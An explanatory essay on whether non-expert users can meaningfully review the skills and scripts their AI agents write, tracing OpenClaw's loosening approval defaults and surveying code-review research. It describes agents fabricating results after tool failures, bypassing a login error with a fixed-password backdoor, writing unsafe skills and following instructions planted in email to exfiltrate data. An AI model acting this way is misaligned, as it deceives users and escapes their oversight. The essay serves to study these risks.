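# Can non-expert users meaningfully review the code their AI agent writes to extend itself?

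## How an agent extends itself and what its user is shown

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools, which let it do things like run commands on a computer, edit files or send messages. Some agents are also capable of self-extension, which means they write code or instructions and save them to use in later work. The agent often saves these as a skill, which is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that it loads when a task needs it.

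Software teams use code review to check new code before they rely on it. A person or a program examines a change (the set of lines added, altered or removed that is reviewed at one time) and accepts, corrects or refuses it. The practice depends on a reviewer who can read code. When an agent extends itself, the reviewer, if there is one, is the user, who may never have written any code.

The owner of a small shop might ask her agent for a weekly summary of her invoices. The agent would work out a method and save it as a skill, made up of a page of instructions in ordinary English and a 180-line script that reads her mail, fills in a spreadsheet and sends her a message with the totals. She can understand the instructions but not the script.

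She is a non-expert user, meaning someone who uses an agent but cannot reliably read or debug program code. The term refers only to her ability with code. She knows her suppliers and roughly what a week's invoices should total, which a programmer looking at the same script would not know. An accountant who writes intricate spreadsheet formulas is also a non-expert user if he can't follow a page of program code. So is someone who took a programming course years ago and can follow most of the script but would probably miss the faulty line.

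### From a request to a working tool

An agent needs very little machinery to extend itself. Pi, a small coding agent, is a convenient example because its author, Zechner, deliberately kept it minimal. *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025) describes its main loop, which passes the user's message to the model, runs whatever tool the model calls, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. Zechner set no maximum number of rounds because he never found a use for one.

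Pi gives the model four basic tools, which read files, write new files, edit a file by replacing an exact passage, and run commands on the command line. None of them is specifically for making new tools, but an agent that can write a file and then run it can make new ones. The model's standing instructions also include the location of Pi's documentation, which the model is to read when the user asks about features or wants something added.

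In *Pi*, a programmer's account of using the agent of that name almost exclusively, Ronacher (2026) describes self-extension as the whole idea of the design. A user who wants Pi to do something new has it write an extension rather than downloading one ("You ask the agent to extend itself"). Pi comes with examples for the agent to work from and can reload an extension while running, so the agent can write code, reload it, test the result and repeat until the extension works. An extension can give the model a new tool alongside the original four, and it can keep its own records on disk between sessions. If a tool breaks in the middle of a job, Ronacher has the agent repair it in a side branch of the conversation and then returns to where he was.

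For the shop owner the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. She types her request. The agent looks through her files and mail to find out where invoices arrive and what her spreadsheet looks like.
2. It writes a script to a file and runs it.
3. The script fails, perhaps on an attachment in an unexpected format. The error message comes back to the model as the result of the command, and the agent edits the script and runs it again, as often as it takes.
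4. It writes the page of instructions, which covers when to use the script, how to start it and what to do if it stops, and saves page and script together as a skill.
5. The following week the agent finds the skill in its list, loads the instructions and runs the script. It does not have to work the method out again.

In step 3, the agent decides from its own test runs whether the script works. By step 5, the script is in regular use, and no person has yet had occasion to look at it. For the owner to see the script before it takes effect, the agent's makers have to build a pause into the loop.

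### The case for self-extension

Supporters have a good argument, which starts with how well the tools fit the user. Ronacher wrote none of his extensions himself. He told Pi what he wanted, and the agent built a box that collects its questions so he can answer them in one place, a to-do list they share, and a skill for writing the notes that accompany his code changes. He also had it make a skill to replace his browser-automation tools. He says nothing was wrong with the old tools, but having the agent make a replacement was easy. He throws skills away when he no longer needs them.

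Ronacher uses many skills, all made by his own agent rather than downloaded. A skill from a public collection contains whatever its author put into it, and the person installing it usually knows nothing about that author. Users whose agents write their skills don't have to trust a stranger's download.

OpenClaw brought the same idea to a wider public. People talk to the agent through a chat service of their choice, and Ronacher explains that its developers built it on Pi's components. In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, Rudolph (2026), community manager at the OpenClaw Foundation, makes the case for its use by people with no interest in programming. In his examples, the agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due, or finds the receipt showing which iPad someone bought for their father and sends the answer to a brother. Rudolph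 argues that people used to have to accept software designed elsewhere, and that they can now shape it around their lives and "actually own" it.

This seems right about fit. No software company will build a product for one shop's invoices, and the owner could not have built it herself. The point about trust applies less well to her. Ronacher reads other engineers' code as part of his work, so he can read any file his agent has written. He also recommends pointing the agent at an extension somebody else has published and asking for a modified version, in which case the new extension is modeled on a stranger's code. The shop owner doesn't have to trust an unknown author, but she now has to trust her agent's work, and whether that is an improvement depends largely on whether she can check it.

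### OpenClaw's review step, June to November 2026

OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, an announcement of 3 June 2026, describes the kind of pause that the bare loop lacks. The project treated skills differently from other files because a user can ignore one bad answer, but with a bad skill "that mistake can become part of how future work is done." A new skill therefore began as a proposal, which the agent stored under a different file name from a live skill and did not run. The user could read the draft instructions, preview any accompanying scripts and templates, and then use, tweak or skip the skill. OpenClaw emphasized tweaking most, arguing that generated work is often almost right.

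OpenClaw's technical documentation from the same month, also titled *Skill Workshop*, described a further safeguard. A user could tell the agent in chat to apply a proposal, but the user then had to allow or refuse the action in an on-screen approval prompt. By default, the agent learned only when asked. If a user turned on unprompted learning, the agent made more proposals but still no live changes. Under these rules, the shop owner could have reviewed her page and her script before either took effect, and if she worked through chat, she would have had to say yes twice, though she could have done so without opening the script.

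By mid-July, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation described a process with fewer checks. Proposals remained and self-learning was still off, but the agent could now apply a proposal without a further prompt unless the user changed a setting. It could therefore draft a skill and put it into use without anyone having seen it. Users who turned the prompt back on saw only the proposal's identifier, the skill's name, a description of at most 160 bytes (about one text message), the number of supporting files and the size of the instructions. The shop owner would have learned that her skill came with one extra file, but nothing about what those 180 lines did. As a precaution, the proposal stayed pending if she didn't answer before the prompt expired.

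The larger change came on 30 August with version 2026.8.1, which the project also called OpenClaw 2.0. According to the release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the changes to skills included removing "redundant" approval prompts by default and making self-learning automatic by default. New installations started in "auto" mode, in which the agent could create skills and alter the ones it had made. People who upgraded kept the setting they had already chosen.

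OpenClaw's only stated reason for dropping the prompts was that they were "redundant". That is fair when a user has just typed "use it", because a second question about the same thing adds little. But the prompts also appeared when the agent applied a proposal that nobody had told it to apply, and in that case the user was not asked at any other point. For automatic learning, the notes describe the benefit, that corrections and hard-won methods become reusable skills, but do not discuss what the user gives up.

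The same release did improve the review for people who kept using it. A decision applied only to the exact version the user had looked at, and a proposal that changed afterwards had to be reviewed again. Automatic rewriting still excluded skills that users had written themselves. But the update combined more than 16,000 separate code contributions, by Rudolph's count, so users had a lot to read through to find out that the defaults had changed.

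For a while, users had less protection than before or after. According to the early September version of OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings*, the background process that looked for lessons in finished work edited skill files directly, with ordinary file tools. Those edits skipped the scan that proposals went through, and OpenClaw saved no snapshot of the earlier version. The documented advice for unwanted edits was to use backups. Repairs that the agent made during a conversation still went through the older process, which included a scan and a record for restoring the earlier version.

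The current arrangement dates from late November. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Skill Workshop*, every change to a learned skill applies immediately, but OpenClaw saves the previous version first and the user can undo the change. An option called "propose" lets the user review changes before they apply. *Skill Workshop* mentions that earlier releases staged learned skills as proposals, but gives no date or reason for the switch.

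### What reaches the user now

Under the November defaults, a learned skill can change without the user asking. At most once a day, OpenClaw archives learned skills that have gone unused for 30 days and has the model shorten one oversized skill, in a rewrite meant to leave its rules unchanged. The agent may also save or correct a skill during a conversation, after hard multi-step work or when a skill has misled it. If it doesn't, a background review may do so later. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, once a conversation has accumulated ten rounds of the loop, the program waits for about 30 seconds of quiet, then gives a copy of the conversation to the same model with an instruction to look for lessons.

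OpenClaw limits this review fairly tightly. The model can use only the tool for managing skills, and it can make at most one change. The reason for the change must be a correction from the user, a method that worked after trial and error, or a faulty step in an existing skill. The model is supposed to leave out details that belong to a single order or date. Most reviews are expected to change nothing. Restrictions on the agent therefore partly replaced the question to the user as it disappeared from the default settings, and in that respect November is a clear improvement on September.

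Suppose the shop owner complains that the summary counted credit notes as invoices. The agent corrects the figures, and a background review then adds the lesson to the skill. In OpenClaw's browser app, a row marked "Learned" appears in the conversation, with the skill's name and an Undo button. If she clicks the name, she sees the current instructions, the supporting files and a history where she can compare versions. By then the new version is already in place, and the agent will use it from the next turn.

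Whether she sees the row depends on where she talks to her agent. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send messages about learned skills to chat services, and it never sends them to Slack, the workplace chat service. Rudolph writes that most people first meet OpenClaw in the browser app, so many users will probably see the row at some point. A shop owner who set up her agent in the browser and has used it through Telegram ever since won't see it unless she goes back and looks. If she turns on chat notices, she gets one line with the skill's name and a few words about what changed, written by the model that made the change. In OpenClaw's sample notice, the agent has updated a skill for releasing software and "tightened the rollback step".

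If she chooses "propose" instead, background reviews save drafts that she can read and then apply or discard. She sees a new skill as a full page of instructions and a change to an existing skill as a comparison with the live version. OpenClaw does not announce drafts, so she has to remember to check the list. Once 50 are waiting, the reviews save no more until she clears some.

"Propose" also covers less than its name might suggest, because it governs only what the agent learns in the background. A skill that the user asks for can still go live directly. The invoice summary is such a skill, so it could take effect as soon as the agent saved it, even if the owner had changed the setting on her first day. A security scan can block the write, but the setting doesn't make the agent wait for her to approve the skill.

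The script is even less open to review. In June, proposals included scripts, and the user could open them before deciding. OpenClaw now describes a draft as containing only the page of instructions and the reason for it. A separate action writes scripts straight into the skill's live folder. Background reviews in "propose" mode cannot use that action, so they cannot add a new script. But when the agent writes one at the owner's request, she could have read only the English page in draft, and she cannot open the 180 lines of script until the agent has put them in place.

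## What can be wrong with the new code and what a review must achieve

The shop owner's 180-line script could be wrong in five ways, and a reviewer needs something different to see each of them.

The agent may have misunderstood the request. She asked for a weekly summary of her invoices, meaning the bills due this week, but the script adds up the bills that arrived this week. A programmer who had never met her could read every line and find nothing wrong. She can catch the mistake without reading any code if she checks the totals closely enough to notice that the electricity bill is missing. She can't count on the agent to ask what she means first. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 logged sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent stopped to ask for clarification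 in about 3% of turns. Users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in roughly 46%, based on a language model's labeling of the prompts.

The script may contain an ordinary bug. For example, a foreign supplier might write twelve hundred and fifty euros as 1.250,00, which the script reads as 1.25. Someone can find this error only by reading the code or already knowing the right answer. The owner knows roughly what a week's invoices come to, so she might miss a twelve-euro error but probably not a twelve-hundred-euro one. The agent may not notice either. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes tests in which agents accepted faulty data from a tool without detecting the problem and then reported specific results they had never obtained. An agent could likewise write a confident summary after the script returned only half the invoices.

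A script can have a security hole and still produce correct totals. Suppose it saves each attachment under the name the sender gave it, without checking that the file will land in the invoice folder. Real suppliers send harmless names, so the weekly summary could be right for years, until somebody sends a name chosen to overwrite a different file. To spot the hole, a reviewer has to read the code and think about what a hostile sender might do.

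The script may have more access than it needs. It only needs to read suppliers' mail, fill in one spreadsheet and message one person, but the agent has given it a login that can also delete mail and write to anyone. This does no harm on its own, but it makes every other fault more dangerous. For that reason, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's authority to act as a separate dimension of risk. (Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language requests, with little or no inspection of the code.) The owner could probably judge this fault herself if she had a plain list of what the script can reach.

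The last possibility is that an outsider planted an instruction. While searching her mail for invoices, the agent read a message containing text aimed at AI agents, and the script now sends a copy of every summary to an outside address. A comment in the code calls this a backup. A reviewer has to notice the line and then ask who wanted it, and whoever planted the instruction had good reason to make the line look routine.

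Agents have been poor at catching malicious code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects and asked agents built on six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the time. When the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result is a reason to be careful with Ronacher's suggestion of having an agent adapt a stranger's extension.

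An agent can introduce a security flaw while fixing a visible error. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 web applications that agents had written almost entirely, and traced how each of 1,186 vulnerabilities arose. A hundred of them appeared when the agent cleared an error by weakening a protection. In one application, the agent got around a login error by adding a second way in, with a fixed password. An agent that keeps editing the invoice script until it runs could do something similar. In nine other cases, the agent followed written instructions that were unsafe, so a reviewer who only compared the code with the request would have passed it. Nine is probably an undercount, since the researchers could see only the instructions that had stayed in the project's files.

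### Why a saved fault comes back

If the agent gets a weekly total wrong in conversation, the mistake affects only that week, because the agent calculates the next one from scratch. If the mistake is in a skill, the agent repeats it every week until somebody changes the skill, and each week without a complaint makes the script look more dependable.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a saved skill can cause harm in three steps. The agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, a later task retrieves the skill, and the agent follows it. In the paper's example, a user asks for an automatic step that sends a project's private settings to a team address, and has the agent save it as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, a request that would be harmless without the saved skill, and the agent sends the settings out again.

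The researchers ran four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), all on the model MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods of learning skills. Each run alternated blocks of malicious and harmless tasks, then finished with three harmless ones in a new session. The researchers wiped everything except the skills between tasks, so only the skills could carry changes forward. All 21 combinations of agent and method wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 did harm there. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

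Half the tasks the agents learned from were attacks, a far higher share than a small shop would find in its mail. The OpenClaw runs also used outside learning methods, so the percentages are weak evidence about OpenClaw's own self-learning. The mechanism does carry over, as does the problem that a user would have good reason to keep the learned skills. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent finished more of its legitimate work in the new session than it did without them.

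Faulty code can also affect what the agent writes next. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure, and more secure code when it was secure. The tests covered GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra added for the C and C++ tasks. If the shop owner's agent used the invoice script as a model for a payroll script, it might well copy the careless handling of file names.

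### How often agents write faulty code

The best evidence from everyday work is the SWE-chat data, which Baumann and colleagues collected from public projects whose developers had agreed to log their sessions. They used records of who had written each line, and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, before and after each saved batch of changes to count the new findings. Code had 0.47 new findings per 1,000 added lines where the agent had written more than 99% of it, 0.15 where people and the agent had shared the work, and 0.12 where people had written all of it. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, and the rest from other agents, including Pi.

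At the rate for agent-written code, about one 180-line script in twelve would contain a finding. This is only a rough guide, because a finding is a matched pattern that an attacker can't always exploit, and because two of Semgrep's rules produced 46% of all findings. The more common of the two concerns outside components in a project's automated build process, and the invoice script has no such process. The other flags file paths that a program puts together without checking them, a problem similar to the security hole in the owner's script. The fourfold gap between agents and people is harder to interpret, because developers chose when to let the agent write everything and may have done so for different kinds of work.

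*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier comparison, found more mixed results. It used automatic checks on more than 500,000 samples written by people and by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people did in Python, but 22,000 more in Java. They also produced more samples with security vulnerabilities in both languages. These models wrote isolated pieces of code and could not run them, whereas an agent can test and correct its work.

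Shao and colleagues tested agents that make and reuse tools on 25 cases, each aimed at a different type of vulnerability. The agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for it. It then received a similar job in which the archive might be dangerous. Another model judged that the agents handled an average of 65.5% of the second jobs unsafely. The tool was vulnerable in 24% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. In the other unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. The eight models tested were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are all now well behind the best models.

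Newer models write better code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, and in every family the newest produced working, secure code more often than the first. How much they have improved depends on the task. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 186 requests for features in real software projects, with only a general reminder to consider security. They tested separately whether each feature worked and whether it was secure. Endor Labs, a software security company, later ran newer models on the same benchmark. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) covers six models on 450 tasks, and *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) includes a test of Claude Code on 48 tasks.

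| Source | Model | Code worked | Code worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Endor Labs | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

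The low figures come partly from the choice of tasks. Zhao and colleagues picked features that human programmers had first written with a security hole, so the original programmers would have scored zero. A script that totals invoices offers fewer chances for such mistakes. Still, in Endor Labs' run of Fable 5.1, 57% of the solutions that passed every functional test were insecure. So the owner's best evidence that her script is sound, which is that it works, is weak evidence that it is secure.

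Small programs can also be vulnerable. Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of their 200 applications, and the group with the smallest applications had the most vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines (0.85, compared with 0.22 in the group with the largest). However, the smallest group had only 15 applications, and all 200 were open to the public internet, where a vulnerability matters more than in a script on one person's computer.

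A skill can also be bad without being dangerous. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents wrote skills for a task in one session and used them in a fresh one. They passed 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points fewer tasks than with no skills, while human-curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment work, reports that agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model) but the skills rarely improved accuracy. But the automatic method in *Skill∞* (2026) reached a pass rate of 60.7% on the SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills and 42.9% for ordinary self-written ones.

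None of these studies examined the scripts that agents save for people who don't program. The share of those scripts with a serious fault could be a few percent or several times that, and it surely differs between scripts that rename photographs and scripts that handle a mailbox.

### When a review is meaningful

A review is meaningful if it meets three conditions: the user learns of the change while she can still stop or reverse it, her decision depends on the content of the change, and a refusal takes effect. She can meet them without reading code. For example, if she checks a script's totals against her own records and refuses the script because they are wrong, her decision depends on what the script does.

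The first condition becomes harder to meet as agents gain independence. Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy by what the person still approves. As the level rises, the person goes from approving each suggestion or set of edits to approving individual commands, and then only the finished result. At the highest level, the agent starts improvements on its own, and the person approves only the policies that govern it and any exceptions. OpenClaw's automatic learning is close to that level. Its "Learned" row with an Undo button can satisfy the condition for an owner who sees it in the browser, but not for one who uses Telegram with the default settings. Undo also can't recall a message that the new script sent before the old one was restored.

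A review fails the second condition if the owner would have given the same answer to a faulty script saved under the same name and description, because her verdict then didn't depend on the content. OpenClaw's optional prompt in July showed none of the script itself, so it would have failed this test for almost any fault in the script.

The third condition matters because a refusal can fail in practice. The agent might save the same procedure again under another name, or a scheduled job might keep running the copy she rejected.

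### What an approval is worth

Even a meaningful review lets some faults through. How much an approval should reassure the user depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of proposed changes that are faulty. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound changes that she rejects.

She approves a faulty change when one arrives and she misses it, which happens in b(1 − d) of all cases. She approves a sound one in (1 − b)(1 − f) of all cases. The probability that an approved change is faulty is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

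P(faulty | approved) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Take b = 5%, d = 60% and f = 10%. These inputs are illustrative, and measured rates for professionals and for people like the shop owner may be quite different. Out of 1,000 changes, the reviewer would decide as follows:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Refused | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

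Of the 875 changes she approves, 20 are faulty, or about 2.3%, so her review cuts the risk by a little more than half. She also rejects 95 sound changes, which account for about three of every four rejections.

Approval is reassuring only if it brings the probability of a fault below b. By the formula, that requires 1 − d to be smaller than b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f). Subtracting b(1 − d) from both sides leaves (1 − b)(1 − d) < (1 − b)(1 − f). If some changes are faulty and some are sound, this holds only when d is greater than f. Refusing more changes therefore doesn't by itself make the approved ones safer. A user who approves everything has d = f = 0, and 5% of what she approves is faulty. If she refused 60% of changes at random, d and f would both be 60%, and 5% of what she approved would still be faulty, but she would have lost most of her useful tools.

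She could even do worse than chance if she distrusts changes that look technical and trusts those with friendly descriptions, and the faulty changes happen to have the friendlier descriptions. With d at 10% and f at 30%, about 6.3% of approved changes would be faulty, so a change she approved would be slightly more likely to be faulty than one nobody had reviewed.

A single value of d also hides the differences between the five kinds of fault. The shop owner might catch most misunderstandings and almost no security holes. Her approval would then be good evidence that the script does what she wanted, but almost no evidence that it is secure. The base rate matters too. If 30% of changes were faulty instead of 5%, and the same reviewer still had d at 60% and f at 10%, 16% of the changes she approved would be faulty.

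Because skills stay in use, the risk that remains after review also adds up. At 2.3% per approved change, and if faults occur independently, the chance that at least one of 30 approved changes is faulty is about 50%. Without review, that chance would be about 79%.

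## How many faults trained reviewers find

Programmers have reviewed one another's code in an organized way for fifty years, and researchers have often counted the faults they find. These counts give some idea of realistic values for the detection rate, d, although many published figures measure something else.

### Formal inspection and what replaced it

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a strict procedure that IBM had been using. The team had about four people: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each first studied the program alone. Then, at a meeting, one member, usually the coder, paraphrased the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others asked questions. When they recognized an error, the moderator wrote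 it down and the meeting moved on. They didn't try to solve problems during the meeting because Fagan thought a team worked best with one aim at a time. The program's author made the corrections afterwards and the moderator checked them. If the corrections touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspected everything again.

The highest detection figure comes from Aetna, an insurance company, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements in 1975. Groups of three to five people inspected the design and then the code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found 8 more per thousand, and six months of use revealed none, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. In another case, involving systems software, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

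Both figures probably overstate the share of errors that inspection finds. Fagan could count only errors that somebody eventually found, and a security hole can easily go unnoticed through testing and six months of ordinary use. The figures also combine two rounds of inspection, and Fagan notes that in the systems case each round alone found less than two thirds. The inspectors also worked from written specifications, so they could recognize when the program departed from what it was supposed to do. The shop owner's script has no specification beyond the sentence she typed.

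Fagan estimated that an inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours. Most organizations now use a lighter process, in which a programmer posts a change in a review tool and one or more colleagues read it when they have time and leave comments. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) note in *Less is More* that this form of review dropped much of the structure that had kept inspections reliable, and that its results are less predictable.

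### What reviewers write about

Much of what reviewers report does not affect whether the program works. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, analyzed nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students. The reviewers found 388 defects in the company's code and 371 in the students', and 75% of them did not affect what the program visibly did. These included uninformative names, missing explanations and code that belonged in a different part of the program. Faults that could make the program fail accounted for about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students. The programmers had already removed some of these faults by testing their code before the reviews.

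Comments about names and structure are useful for a program that people will maintain for years. Mäntylä and Lassenius add that looking for such defects makes little sense if nobody will develop the program further. The shop owner mainly wants correct totals and no nasty surprises, so most of a professional reviewer's usual comments on her script would be of limited use to her. Some might also be wrong. In an earlier analysis of 130 inspection sessions, which Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, 22% of the findings were false alarms and only 18% were faults that caused failures.

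Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of Microsoft reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned the code's long-term maintainability.

The title doesn't follow from the 15%, as the software blog Entropic Thoughts argues in *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*. The post draws a comparison with smoking. About 15% of smokers get lung cancer, yet smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancer cases. Similarly, knowing that 15% of review comments concern faults isn't enough to work out what share of the faults reviewers found. If reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them identify real faults, they have found 75% of the faults in code that had 20, but only 10% in code that had 150.

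Entropic Thoughts adds that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would include one about a defect. That estimate is slightly high. With 15% of comments about defects, each review would average 0.6 such comments, and if these fell at random, about 48% of reviews would have at least one. But the objection is correct, and it applies equally to the 75% from Mäntylä and Lassenius. Neither the 15% nor the 75% measures how many faults the reviewers missed.

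When reviewers at Microsoft had never seen a part of the code before, its author judged only 33% of their comments useful. By their third review of the same part, the figure was 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. If the shop owner asked a friend who programs to look over her script, the friend would be reading it for the first time.

### Experiments with known faults

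To measure the share of faults that reviewers find, researchers must know which faults the code contains, so they plant faults in it or choose code whose faults they already know.

In one such experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or more effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the differences between them may have come from how readily they reported a suspected problem. Reporting more readily increases both d and f, the false alarm rate, so finding many vulnerabilities is weak evidence of good judgment.

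*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations, similar in length to the invoice script. The code contained one vulnerability, and the researchers did not mention security beforehand.

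For 80 of the participants, the vulnerability was an SQL injection, a standard textbook example. The program inserted user input directly into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command instead of an employee number. The other 66 participants received a version that let employees buy extra vacation days but did not reject negative numbers. An employee who bought minus five days would have received money instead of paying. Both vulnerabilities arise because the program accepts input without checking it, and Braz and colleagues considered both easy to fix.

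In the first review, 52 of the 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the problem with negative numbers. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the remaining 28 then found the injection, and seven of the remaining 52 found the negative-number problem. Even after being told that a vulnerability existed, 19% of the first group and 68% of the second did not find it.

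The code also contained an ordinary bug that made the program handle an unusual case incorrectly. In the first review, 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found it. No one else found it in the second review.

In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues compared four ways of asking for a review. They planted two vulnerabilities in 160 lines of code that registered users for a web service. The code wrote users' private details to an error log if registration failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break. The researchers assigned 150 participants to four groups. They asked one group for an ordinary review and another to look for security problems. They gave the other two groups the same security request and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items that all applied to this code.

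| Group | Found the private details in the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security request | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Security request and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Security request and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The request made a very large difference. The checklists had no statistically significant additional effect, even though each included items about the two planted vulnerabilities.

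The participants in both experiments were volunteers who reviewed unfamiliar code online, with little at stake. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be more attentive when they review changes to their own products. The experiments also don't measure f. Every participant received vulnerable code, so we can't tell how often a developer looking hard for security problems would have refused a sound change. The results from the 30 hired developers suggest that false alarms might well have increased too.

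### What a prompt can and can't do

A reviewer can miss a fault because she isn't looking for it or because she wouldn't recognize it. A warning helps with the first problem. Most of the developers who found the SQL injection only after the warning said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. One had been looking mainly for good programming practices.

Developers seem to forget about security even when they consider it important. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what problems they looked for in reviews, and only nine mentioned security. When later asked about security, 111 said that they always considered it. Fagan had similarly written that people "have to be taught or prompted" to find errors in general, and he gave inspectors lists of common errors with the signs that usually revealed them.

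A prompt is much less useful to someone who lacks the knowledge to act on it. The tailored checklist directed reviewers to the weak password protection, but 13 of 41 still missed it. One developer who had used a checklist said they had considered MD5 during the review and thought it was a good choice. In the vacation experiment, eight of the explanations for missing the negative numbers were that the developer had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

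So an approval prompt to check the script for security problems would probably achieve very little, because the shop owner has never learned to recognize them. She could do more with a prompt about something she already understands, such as a notice that the script sends email to an address she has never used.

### Whether AI-written code is harder to judge

Braz and colleagues wrote the code for their experiments and planted the faults themselves. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that faults in an agent's code are harder to see. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. A person reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its tests can approve it without understanding it, while believing that she does. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well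 they understand everyday devices such as can openers and sewing machines, and Spinellis expects the same to be true of code.

Spinellis also thinks AI-written faults look different from human ones. When a human programmer makes a mistake, a colleague who thinks differently may well notice it. A language model writes whatever is most likely to come next, so its code tends to look correct even when it isn't. The argument is reasonable, but he offers no measurements of how often reviewers miss faults in AI-written code.

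Developers report being more careful with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. If they were still uncertain about a change, 43.9% would block it if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a human had. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey about changes that had passed automated tests. For all eight types of change, respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written version without further explanation. This second survey probably exaggerates the difference, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

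These surveys record what developers say they do. In experiments, labeling code as AI-written has had mixed effects. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labeling the revision as AI-written or human-written made no statistically supported difference, but the complexity of the code did. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues also describe a smaller laboratory study in which 28 students repaired AI-generated code. Telling the students that AI had generated it increased some of their checking and improved some aspects of their performance.

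In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) describe a larger experiment at Microsoft. They showed 447 engineers the same four pieces of code and varied what the label revealed about the author. Disclosing the use of AI had no detectable effect on the ratings, but engineers rated code somewhat lower for quality, readability and security when the label said that a junior engineer had written it. Almost all participants used AI to write code themselves, so people less accustomed to it might react differently to the AI label.

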